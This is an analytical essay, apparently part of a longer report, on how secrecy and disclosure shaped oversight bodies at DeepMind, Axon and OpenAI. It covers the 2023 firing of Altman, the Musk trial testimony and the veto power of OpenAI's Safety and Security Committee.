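The board seems to have met at least once. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quotes Mallaby's account of a gathering at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The reviewer identifies it as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, presumably the one DeepMind had obtained in the sale. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, listened to DeepMind's plans there. According to Mallaby, they then used what they had heard to "double-cross" DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, when they backed the founding of OpenAI.

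It is hard to see what rule would have helped Hassabis, even if from his side this looks like a case for tighter confidentiality. A secrecy agreement can stop members from repeating a plan, but it can't easily stop them from deciding that the plan is dangerous and starting a competitor. Publishing the members' names might have led somebody to ask about conflicts of interest, but the most important conflict did not exist yet because OpenAI had not been founded when the board met.

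DeepMind's managers also sought more independence from Google but failed to get it. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarized a *Wall Street Journal* report that Alphabet had called off the talks in late April 2021. The managers' proposals had included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google later merged DeepMind with its Brain research team, a reorganization that Hassabis explained to staff in a note published by Google DeepMind.

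It is odd that the founders had to bargain for independence if a contract already gave their board control of the company's most important technology. The contract may have been weaker than Hodson's source believed, or it may have been as strong as described but applied only to AGI, leaving Google in charge of everything DeepMind did in the meantime. Outsiders cannot tell without reading the contract. Because the board's powers were secret as well as its discussions, even a well-informed journalist could not establish whether Google had broken a promise in 2021.

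### Advisers who signed no secrecy agreement

DeepMind's health unit, which built tools for Britain's National Health Service, took a much more open approach. When the unit launched in 2016, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman picked nine outside reviewers, none of whom had worked with him before. According to their first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017), the reviewers signed no nondisclosure agreements and could talk to the press whenever they wished. They set their own agenda and hired experts without asking DeepMind's permission. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for this work and agreed to raise the figure when they spent £59,315. The reviewers were unpaid. Suleyman admitted in the same report that the company's lawyers had needed some convincing to go without nondisclosure agreements.

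The reviewers used this freedom to commission evidence. A security firm examined DeepMind's systems, including its data center, and found eleven vulnerabilities, ten minor and one of medium severity. A consultancy found that clinicians could not operate the app while wearing surgical gloves. The panel published these reports alongside its own, so readers could check its conclusions against the evidence without seeing any minutes. Readers therefore had to rely less on the panel's word than they usually do under rationale transparency.

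The panel published less about the most contested issue, the transfer of patient records to DeepMind. In late 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London had sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients so that it could test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to kidney injuries. The panel asked a law firm for an opinion on the transfer. DeepMind gave the firm full access to unredacted documents, and the panel published a summary of the opinion. In the firm's view, DeepMind had only processed data on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was a matter for the hospital. The panel could comment freely on DeepMind but had no role in reviewing the hospital, and it did not pursue the question further. Britain's information commissioner then found that the hospital had broken the law.

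In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) added twelve principles on matters such as privacy, profit and staff who raise concerns. DeepMind agreed to assess itself against them every year. King (2018) replied publicly for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*. The panel could ask questions and publish its judgments, but it could impose no consequences beyond embarrassment.

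That was too little for Mike Bracken, one of the panel's nine original members, who quit in December 2017. Several people familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. Bracken had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind told Hodson it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, argued that it was "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members could speak openly.

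Bracken and Huppert wanted different things. A non-executive director can vote on what the company does but owes it confidentiality, while a reviewer with no vote and no secrecy agreement can make problems public but can't make the company fix them.

In November 2018, Google created its own health division, and five days later it was announced that DeepMind Health would join it. Partner hospitals had three days' notice. The move looked to critics like a breach of Suleyman's 2016 promise that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind answered that contracts would move only if the hospitals agreed, and that the change did not let Google use the data for other products. The reviewers had chosen DeepMind Health's relationship with Alphabet as a topic for that year's report, but they had no power to stop the move.

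In a response collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society had urged other companies working with sensitive data to copy the arrangement. By June 2018 the panel knew of only one similar body, the Guardian Council at Yoti.

### Axon's board and the armed drones

Axon's AI Ethics Board had the clearest effect on a product. Its dozen members were academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. In 2019 they advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon followed the advice. Government Fleet reports that the board also stopped a plan for software that would gather intelligence from social media.

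Axon's relationship with its board broke down over a drone carrying a Taser. According to the Policing Project (2023), a group at New York University's law school, Axon told the board about the idea in 2021. At that stage the drone was for police, who might use it to disarm someone without firing a gun. The board worried that officers would misuse it and that it would do the most harm in communities that police already watch too closely. After more than a year of discussion, members voted 8–4 to recommend against even a small pilot.

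A few weeks later, after the mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a different plan, to develop Taser drones for schools and other public places. Smith thought they could do for shootings what sprinklers do for fires. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board had never considered using the drones this way. Before the announcement, members had pleaded with the company to hold back, and afterwards they criticized it in public.

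Nine of the twelve members of Axon's ethics board resigned on June 6, 2022, saying they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner" (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). Axon said the same day that it was halting the Taser drone project. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) places the halt after the resignations, so they probably contributed, although the plan had also drawn plenty of criticism from others.

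The nine members who resigned seem to have objected to more than the drone itself. If the twelve who voted were the twelve on the board in June, only eight had opposed the pilot, so at least one of the nine had been willing to let it go ahead. The nine shared a complaint about process, saying in Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Smith maintained that the idea belonged in a public debate about school safety. Barry Friedman, one of the members, replied that this was "really just jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

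Axon's board changed at least two products and probably helped to stop a third. But the company could ignore the board whenever the chief executive felt strongly enough, and Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

### Resignation as a sanction

Advisers who cannot block a decision can still resign, but they can do so only once, and afterwards they no longer see the company's plans. Resignations also remove the company's harshest critics, leaving a friendlier board. Threatening to resign is therefore more useful than resigning, but only while the company believes the threat and cares about the damage. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones despite his board's pleas, so either he didn't expect mass resignations or he thought the drones were worth them.

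The damage depends mostly on what the departing members are allowed to say. After the Axon resignations, Smith called it unfortunate that some members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. If the nine had been barred from speaking, his would have been the only account, and readers might have concluded that a few academics had quit out of impatience. Because they could speak, people also learned about the 8–4 vote and the year of discussion that the announcement had skipped. The former members published a full report on the project in January 2023.

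Permission to speak is not enough if the member says little. Acquisti's short explanation left people to guess what he objected to. Bracken was under no secrecy agreement, but Hodson's readers learned Bracken's reasons from other people, more than a year after he left. A company can also blame a busy schedule more easily for one departure than for nine on the same day.

Axon's former members could also criticize the plan without revealing much that was secret, because Smith had already announced it. If Axon had quietly started building the drones, the members would have had to choose between keeping a confidence and explaining themselves. A confidentiality agreement could prevent this conflict by letting members disclose what they recommended, whether the company consulted them and why they left, while protecting technical details and personal data.

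Employees can also resign and explain why in public, though they usually lose more by doing so. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes how one employee spent months asking senior people to act to keep the company's commitment against supporting autonomous weapons. Nearly all of them declined, and the employee left and publicly explained why.

### How the four compare

| | Google's council | DeepMind's ethics board | DeepMind Health's reviewers | Axon's board |
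|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Public from the first day | Never published | Public, with declared interests | Public |
| Rules and powers | Advice only | Secret contract, known from anonymous sources | Open terms; no power to block anything | Advice only, with a promise of consultation |
| Evidence received | None | DeepMind's plans, at one meeting | Unredacted contracts and audits; most of the audits published | Details of the police drone, but not of the school version |
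| Deliberation | Never took place; a summary was due | Closed | Closed | Closed, but the drone vote came out |
| Decisions with reasons | None | None known | Two annual reports | Advice on face recognition; drone report only after the resignations |
| What the company did next | Ended the council | Unknown | Replied in public, then moved the unit into Google | Followed the advice on face recognition, overrode it on drones, then halted |

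The two boards that demonstrably influenced anything kept their discussions private and published their conclusions, and both had seen real evidence before publishing. This pattern is weak because there are only four cases, and it has another explanation. DeepMind Health and Axon had commercial reasons to listen because they sold to hospitals and police forces, which answer to the public and can switch suppliers. Google's council would have advised a company that depended far less on any one customer.

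Google's council ended even though its members had been named publicly, and keeping members' names secret did not obviously protect DeepMind's board. Outsiders most needed to know whether each company could ignore its board, but they could not find this out about DeepMind's.

### What came afterwards

When Google closed its council, it said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. It did not replace the council with a similar public panel. Google DeepMind now relies on internal safety councils. Smith said Axon would keep seeking diverse perspectives.

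Hassabis, who once obtained a private board to control AGI, has since proposed an outside standards body. The leading AI companies would at first voluntarily give it their models for review, up to 30 days before release. Unlike ATEAC, it would see the models themselves, and no single company could shut it down. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* collects several objections. Connor Leahy, who thinks only a full halt to development would be enough, considers the plan too weak for the danger Hassabis describes. Eli Tyre asks whether it would cover a model that a company never releases but uses internally to build more powerful AI.

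## How did secrecy shape the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in 2023?

Unlike the advisers at Google and Axon, who could object, publish or resign, OpenAI's directors could fire the chief executive. They fired Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. Four of the six board members backed the removal: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who lost his board seat in the same decision and quit in protest. By the following Tuesday, the board had agreed to take Altman back.

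The directors prepared the removal in secret and announced it with almost no explanation, and their successors commissioned a private inquiry. Secrecy served a different purpose at each stage and worked better at some than at others. Outsiders can now judge this in some detail because most of the people closest to the firing testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, and his case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

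### Preparing the removal

In a deposition in Musk's case on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those remaining were not obviously friendly with Altman. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

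The outside directors, or possibly D'Angelo alone, asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. When a lawyer asked what harm a leak would have done, he called it "a generalized concern". He said he had kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". By "them" he seems to have meant the discussions, not documents.

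Sutskever's fear was reasonable. Altman and Brockman would presumably have voted against their own removal, so the other four directors all had to vote for it. If Altman had won over just one of them, the vote would have been tied. Later events also support Sutskever's judgment. Secrecy helped the directors complete the vote, but once Altman knew, he organized a counter-campaign, and Sutskever himself changed sides within days.

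Secrecy also left the directors with inadequately checked evidence. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he fully believed what Murati told him and had not checked the claims with the other people involved. One claim, about why Altman had left the startup incubator Y Combinator, went from the executive Brad Lightcap to Murati and then to Sutskever, who never asked Lightcap about it. In the memo, Sutskever suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether they had done so.

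Reports that all come through one source are weaker evidence than the same number from independent sources. Suppose a director starts out undecided about whether a chief executive is habitually deceptive, and each of ten reported episodes is twice as likely to come up if he is. Ten reports from ten unconnected people would raise the odds to 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1. But if all ten come through one colleague, and there is a one-in-ten chance that this colleague would have told the same stories either way, the odds cannot rise above about 10 to 1, no matter how many more stories the colleague adds. Three independent confirmations, each also twice as likely if the chief executive is deceptive, would raise them to about 80 to 1.

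The board's actual case was stronger than this, because screenshots are harder to slant than stories and the directors had dealt with Altman themselves. But 10 to 1 may be enough for a director to lose confidence in someone and still be far too little to persuade several hundred employees who like their boss.

Secrecy explains only some of the missing checks. Asking Lightcap about Altman could well have alerted Altman. But when OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him to do so, and did not mention that risk. He also called the process rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He still thought secondhand knowledge could be useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation".

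The directors could have acted in secret and still verified the claims against Altman, because they needed secrecy only until they had four votes. They could then have put him on leave, hired an outside firm to investigate, and let him respond before they made a final decision. Staff might still have revolted, but the directors would have been asking them to wait for a conclusion rather than accept one without evidence.

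### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

One section of Sutskever's memo was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB was the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that OpenAI had set up with Microsoft to review models before release. "Jason" was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

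In testimony played at the trial, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, both covered the exchange. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey had published a similar account in March 2025, in which Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said it.

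Altman rejected the general charge, telling the court that he was honest and trustworthy, that there had been "misunderstandings", and that he wasn't aware of some of the specific accusations, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. OpenAI's lawyer had already used Sutskever's deposition to show that Sutskever had little first-hand knowledge of the Turbo episode.

| Question | What the witnesses said |
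|---|---|
| Did Altman tell Murati that the lawyers had exempted the model? | Murati testified that he did |
| Had the lawyers exempted it? | Murati understood that they had not; Sutskever never asked Kwon |
| Did Altman knowingly misreport them? | Murati did not think he was telling the truth; Altman denied being dishonest |
| Did Altman want the model to skip the review? | Sutskever thought he knew in 2023, and later realized that he had not |
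| Did GPT-4 Turbo go through the DSB in the end? | Sutskever did not know |

Murati's testimony is good evidence on the first two questions and weaker on the third, because she could not know what Altman believed. An honest mix-up is possible, since a chief executive in a hurry might hear a lawyer say that no contract requires a review and wrongly conclude that the review is unnecessary. The testimony also doesn't settle whether the DSB's own rules required it to review a cheaper version of a model that was already on sale.

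The outside directors had less direct knowledge of the dispute than any of these people. They heard about it from Sutskever, who had heard from Murati what Altman had said about Kwon. To find out whether the DSB had reviewed a model, a director needed its records. Hagey reports that Altman told the board the DSB had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that Toner asked for the evidence and found approval for only one. Her check required no publicity or confrontation, and it worked because she asked for a document instead of an assurance. The directors could have made such checks routine by having the DSB send them its decisions directly.

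The board missed bigger things too, including the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner testified she learned about from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto reported from the courtroom that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point. In OpenAI's defense, the company had considered ChatGPT a low-key research preview and did not expect it to become a huge product.

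Directors sometimes still had doubts about a deal after conflicts of interest were disclosed to them. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) collects reports of Zilis's testimony about a proposed deal to buy power from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. Both men disclosed those interests and did not vote. Zilis still had a bad feeling about the deal, because Helion had not yet shown that it could produce power at scale and the deal looked nothing like others the board had considered. Because she knew about the conflict of interest, she could at least take it into account when judging the deal.

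### A director who criticized the company in public

In October 2023, a month before the firing, Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. The paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude while OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Sutskever recalled in his deposition that the paper praised Anthropic. He found it a strange thing for a director of OpenAI to write and thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and supported the idea at least at one point.

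Toner's criticism rested on public information, so she had not broken a confidence, but it still put her board seat at risk. If an ally of Altman's had replaced her, the board would probably have split three to three over his removal. DeepMind Health's reviewers could criticize their company in print every year partly because they had no vote to lose. A director with real power can lose more than she gains by publishing a mildly critical paper, even when everything in it is true.

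### The announcement

In its public post on November 17, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no examples. It also described "a deliberative review process", although the law firm WilmerHale later found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry.

Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the removal only at the last minute. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said he had been "very stunned", according to Techzine. Murati, who became interim chief executive, testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she feared that the company would blow up. Ronan Farrow, who investigated the episode for *The New Yorker* with Andrew Marantz, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s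 Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman was meanwhile describing the board's reason to investors as something "vaporous"; the board had published nothing that investors could have used to dispute that description.

The directors did speak frankly about whether OpenAI had to survive, and this probably hurt them. Sutskever described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This is defensible in principle, since OpenAI's nonprofit board owed its duty to humanity and not to the business. But she was speaking to the company's own executives, who had not yet heard what Altman had done wrong.

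That same weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as more supportive. The proposal soon failed because of practical obstacles. Keeping the talks secret almost certainly helped the board, because staff would have revolted faster and more angrily if they had learned on Saturday that the directors were discussing a takeover with a competitor.

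The directors have only partly explained why they said so little. Toner testified that they had talked about "a pattern of behavior" and that there was no single cause, so they could not point to one incident that explained the decision. They also had a source to protect. Hagey reports that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati, and had been counting on her to calm the staff. Toner said in her deposition that Murati was not interested in telling her team about her part in the decision. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Toner as saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Directors also have a legal duty to keep company business confidential, which makes any detailed statement risky.

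The directors may not have expected to need an explanation. WilmerHale found that they had not anticipated that the firing would destabilize the company, and Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. This mistake probably came from preparing in secret, since the directors could hardly ask managers how staff would react to a decision they were hiding from those managers.

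The board could have protected Murati without staying completely silent. The directors knew firsthand that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling them. Saying so in the announcement would have given "not consistently candid" a concrete meaning without exposing a source or a trade secret. The example was true and easy to understand, though some readers would have found it a petty complaint about a year-old product launch. Toner told the story publicly in 2024, too late to help the board.

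### Would a fuller explanation have saved the board?

Many people have concluded that the board lost because it would not explain itself. Murati's request for a fuller justification and Altman's success with investors give this some support. The other explanation is that staff were loyal to Altman and had money at stake. A sale of employees' shares was pending at the time and went through in early 2024 at a valuation of about $80 billion. Employees who expected to sell at that price had a strong reason to want the old management back, whatever Altman had told the directors.

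Even the two people who knew the evidence best ended up wanting Altman back, which suggests that a summary of Sutskever's memo would probably not have persuaded the average engineer to hold out against the threat of OpenAI's collapse. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had supplied most of the evidence in it. In 2023 Murati told staff that she did not feel comfortable about Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence, according to Karen Hao's reporting, which Fortune (2025) cites. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and that he had not been worried about losing his shares.

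The threat of collapse also reinforced itself. An engineer might prefer to stay at OpenAI without Altman as long as most colleagues stayed too. Once the engineer expected the others to leave, leaving became the safer choice, and Microsoft's willingness to hire them made it safer still. By Monday nearly all of the staff had signed the letter threatening to leave. By then, each employee had to judge what everyone else would do, and evidence about Altman's honesty no longer addressed that question.

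A better explanation would therefore have had to come early and reach the few people whom others followed, above all Murati and Nadella. If Murati had told the staff on Friday afternoon why she had gone to the board, fewer people might have signed. The directors could not make her do this, but they could have found out before they voted whether she would.

People can also sign a near-unanimous letter despite having doubts. Goldman (2024) contrasted OpenAI's unity in November with its condition six months later, when several prominent insiders had quit and accused the company of abandoning its principles. Some signatories might have been open to the board's case if anyone had made it. A fuller explanation would probably have slowed the revolt and strengthened the directors' position in negotiating Altman's return, but it would have been much less likely to keep him out.

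### The review that followed

Altman's return came with conditions. California Insider reported that, at the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed him about having required the removal of the original board and a new board vetted with Nadella's approval. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a special committee to investigate the firing, and the committee hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023.

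The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board. It published the committee's summary of the findings, which takes up about a page. According to the summary:

- A breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the firing.
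- The board's public post had accurately recounted its decision and its reasons.
- The directors had not fired Altman over the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its development work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
- The directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.
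- They had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

These findings cover the board's reasons and its legal powers, but not whether Altman had misled the directors, which was the question most readers cared about. The second finding doesn't settle that question, because a statement can accurately recount a board's reasons even if those reasons rest on a mistake. The last is compatible with almost any amount of dishonesty, since few things short of a crime would oblige a board to fire somebody.

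The third finding seems to conflict with the memo, which had a section on the Deployment Safety Board. They can be consistent if the directors were worried about Altman's honesty about safety reviews rather than the dangers of GPT-4 Turbo. But a reader who knew only the summary would reasonably have concluded that safety had nothing to do with the removal. A chief executive who misreports whether a model needs a safety review is a safety problem for a board whose job includes overseeing safety, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

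The scope of the inquiry is uncertain. The committee wrote in its summary that WilmerHale had examined the management and governance issues raised with the old board, plus others the firm identified itself. *An OA update*, a forum post from around the time the review ended, relays a rumor that the inquiry covered only the firing and that investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality. If the rumor is right about confidentiality, the review had the drawbacks of both secrecy and openness, because employees had no protection for speaking candidly about a chief executive who was back in charge, and the public could not read what they said.

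The WilmerHale inquiry apparently produced no written report. Tech Brew says this in its summary of Farrow and Marantz's April 2026 investigation, and it fits the committee's own account, which mentions several briefings from WilmerHale but no document. Lawyers sometimes advise clients to take findings orally because a report can leak or turn up in a lawsuit. If there is no report, nobody can check the published summary against the full findings, and OpenAI cannot release a report after a few years, as the Federal Reserve does with its transcripts.

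It also means that much of what the review found exists only in a few people's memories. One of them, Summers, left the board in November 2025 for unrelated reasons (Bloomberg Government, *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties*, 2025). A new director who wanted to know what the company learned about Altman in 2024 would have to ask Taylor.

The published summary works as an attestation, a public statement about confidential material by people who have seen it. Its value depends on how far readers trust those people. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence. But both had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied to the directors would have reopened a crisis they had just helped to end. They may still have been right, but outsiders have good reason to want more than their word.

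The same announcement included some useful changes, such as a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addresses one weakness of the 2023 process, in which complaints about the chief executive relied on a director who happened to be unhappy with him, though whether it works depends on who reads the messages.

### Testimony under oath

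Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people and obtained the memos that the board had kept private. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Marantz said there was no single smoking gun, or the public would have heard about it long before. This partly vindicates the directors, who had said the same about their reasons. It also suggests that publishing the memos in November 2023 would have started an argument about dozens of small episodes rather than settling the dispute.

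The trial began a few weeks later, and jurors heard from Toner and McCauley about the decision to fire Altman. Toner described a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reported on recorded testimony from a former director who voted for the removal because of what the director saw as a pattern of lies and deception. Sutskever confirmed on the stand that he had written the memo. Altman said he had not been trying to deceive the board and criticized how it handled his removal.

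Cross-examination brought out weaknesses on both sides that the 2024 summary had left out. OpenAI's lawyer established, claim by claim, that Sutskever had not checked his information, and Musk's side put the directors' complaints about Altman in front of a jury. Murati's evidence was awkward for everyone. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field wrote that the documents mostly made Murati's own story more confusing, since she had helped to make the case against Altman and then worked to get him back.

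However, a trial is an odd way to review a board's decision. The legal dispute was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the lawyers asked about the firing because it helped their clients. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes how Musk's team used the firing to argue that even OpenAI's directors had not trusted Altman. Sutskever's lawyer repeatedly objected that questions about how the board had worked were irrelevant.

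The advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Neither the judge nor the jury had to decide whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023 or whether they had been right to fire him.

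## What do labs' safety committees disclose about their decisions today?

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. The committee later gained the power to stop a release, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have made OpenAI promise to let the committee keep that power. Most of what outsiders know about how the committee has used it comes from a few sentences its chair said in court.

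### From advice to a veto

The SSC began as an advisory committee that included Altman, and OpenAI chose Bret Taylor, who already chaired the full board, to lead it.

In September 2024, OpenAI turned the SSC into an independent committee under Zico Kolter. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

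A year later OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company.
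- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the safety information that the board receives.
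- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition requiring that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met this condition. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also advises the US government's center for AI standards, where he recuses himself from anything involving OpenAI.

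*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts eleven directors, of whom two sit only on the nonprofit board and the rest sit on both boards. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on the SSC, most of its members also help run the company it checks. D'Angelo is also chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. This kind of dependence makes private meetings less useful for candor, though it doesn't prove that anyone has reviewed a model too leniently.

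The published terms are unusually specific, but they define the SSC's power by referring to documents that outsiders can't read. According to the memorandum, the committee has the authorities that the nonprofit's board granted it in a written consent of September 15, 2024, and an approval right "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. Neither the consent nor the contract is public, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates at two groups that monitor OpenAI's promises. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter told the Associated Press the committee covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and not only existential risks. But OpenAI has not published its own definition of the committee's scope, so outsiders do not know, for example, whether the SSC had any say in the company's contract with the Pentagon.

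Not For Private Gain also tried to check OpenAI's compliance with twenty of its commitments. It rated five as "compliant" and eight as "presumed compliant", the latter mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. Those eight included the SSC's approval right and its chair's access to meetings. This is a fair indication of how much outsiders can verify, since some of OpenAI's most determined critics, working from a signed legal agreement, could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments.

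California's attorney general can see more. The office must receive the contract and any important amendments, as well as advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. It can also take a dispute to court in San Francisco. In Bovens's terms, the office is a real forum, and probably the strongest one the SSC faces. But the regular meetings in the memorandum are with company executives and members of a different nonprofit committee, and the memorandum doesn't require the SSC's own members to appear and explain a decision.

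### Two delays, and how little they reveal

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit on May 12, 2026. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported him saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he also said that the committee had delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

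Kolter's testimony is useful evidence because he spoke under oath and with direct knowledge, and it makes it unlikely that the SSC simply approves whatever it receives. But at least in the widely quoted passages, he did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long, or why. "Requested" is also an odd word for a body that can halt a release, though it may only be politeness.

Before that testimony, outsiders could not tell why there had been no visible veto. Managers might have been fixing problems in advance because they expected the committee to object, the committee might have been stopping things quietly, or it might have been doing nothing. The two formal delays make the last explanation much less plausible, but a count of delays does little to show whether a committee does its job well.

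Suppose two companies each bring twenty models to their safety committees. The careful company brings one unsafe model, which its committee catches. The careless company brings four, and its committee catches only one. Outsiders see one delay in twenty at both companies, although the careless company has released three unsafe models and the careful company has released none. Seeing more cases would not help outsiders tell the companies apart, because the rate of delays would stay the same at both. Seeing the committees' reasons might help. If the careless company's committee had to explain each approval publicly, an outsider could notice that it had accepted a weak argument.

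With OpenAI's recent delays, by contrast, outsiders know the reason but not who decided. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) linked to a wider push within the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up. In another delay, in August 2026, OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

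OpenAI announced both decisions as its own. A company would obviously rather present a delay as its own idea, and a committee may let it do so to keep its cooperation. I can only guess, but this kind of quiet influence is probably common on boards generally.

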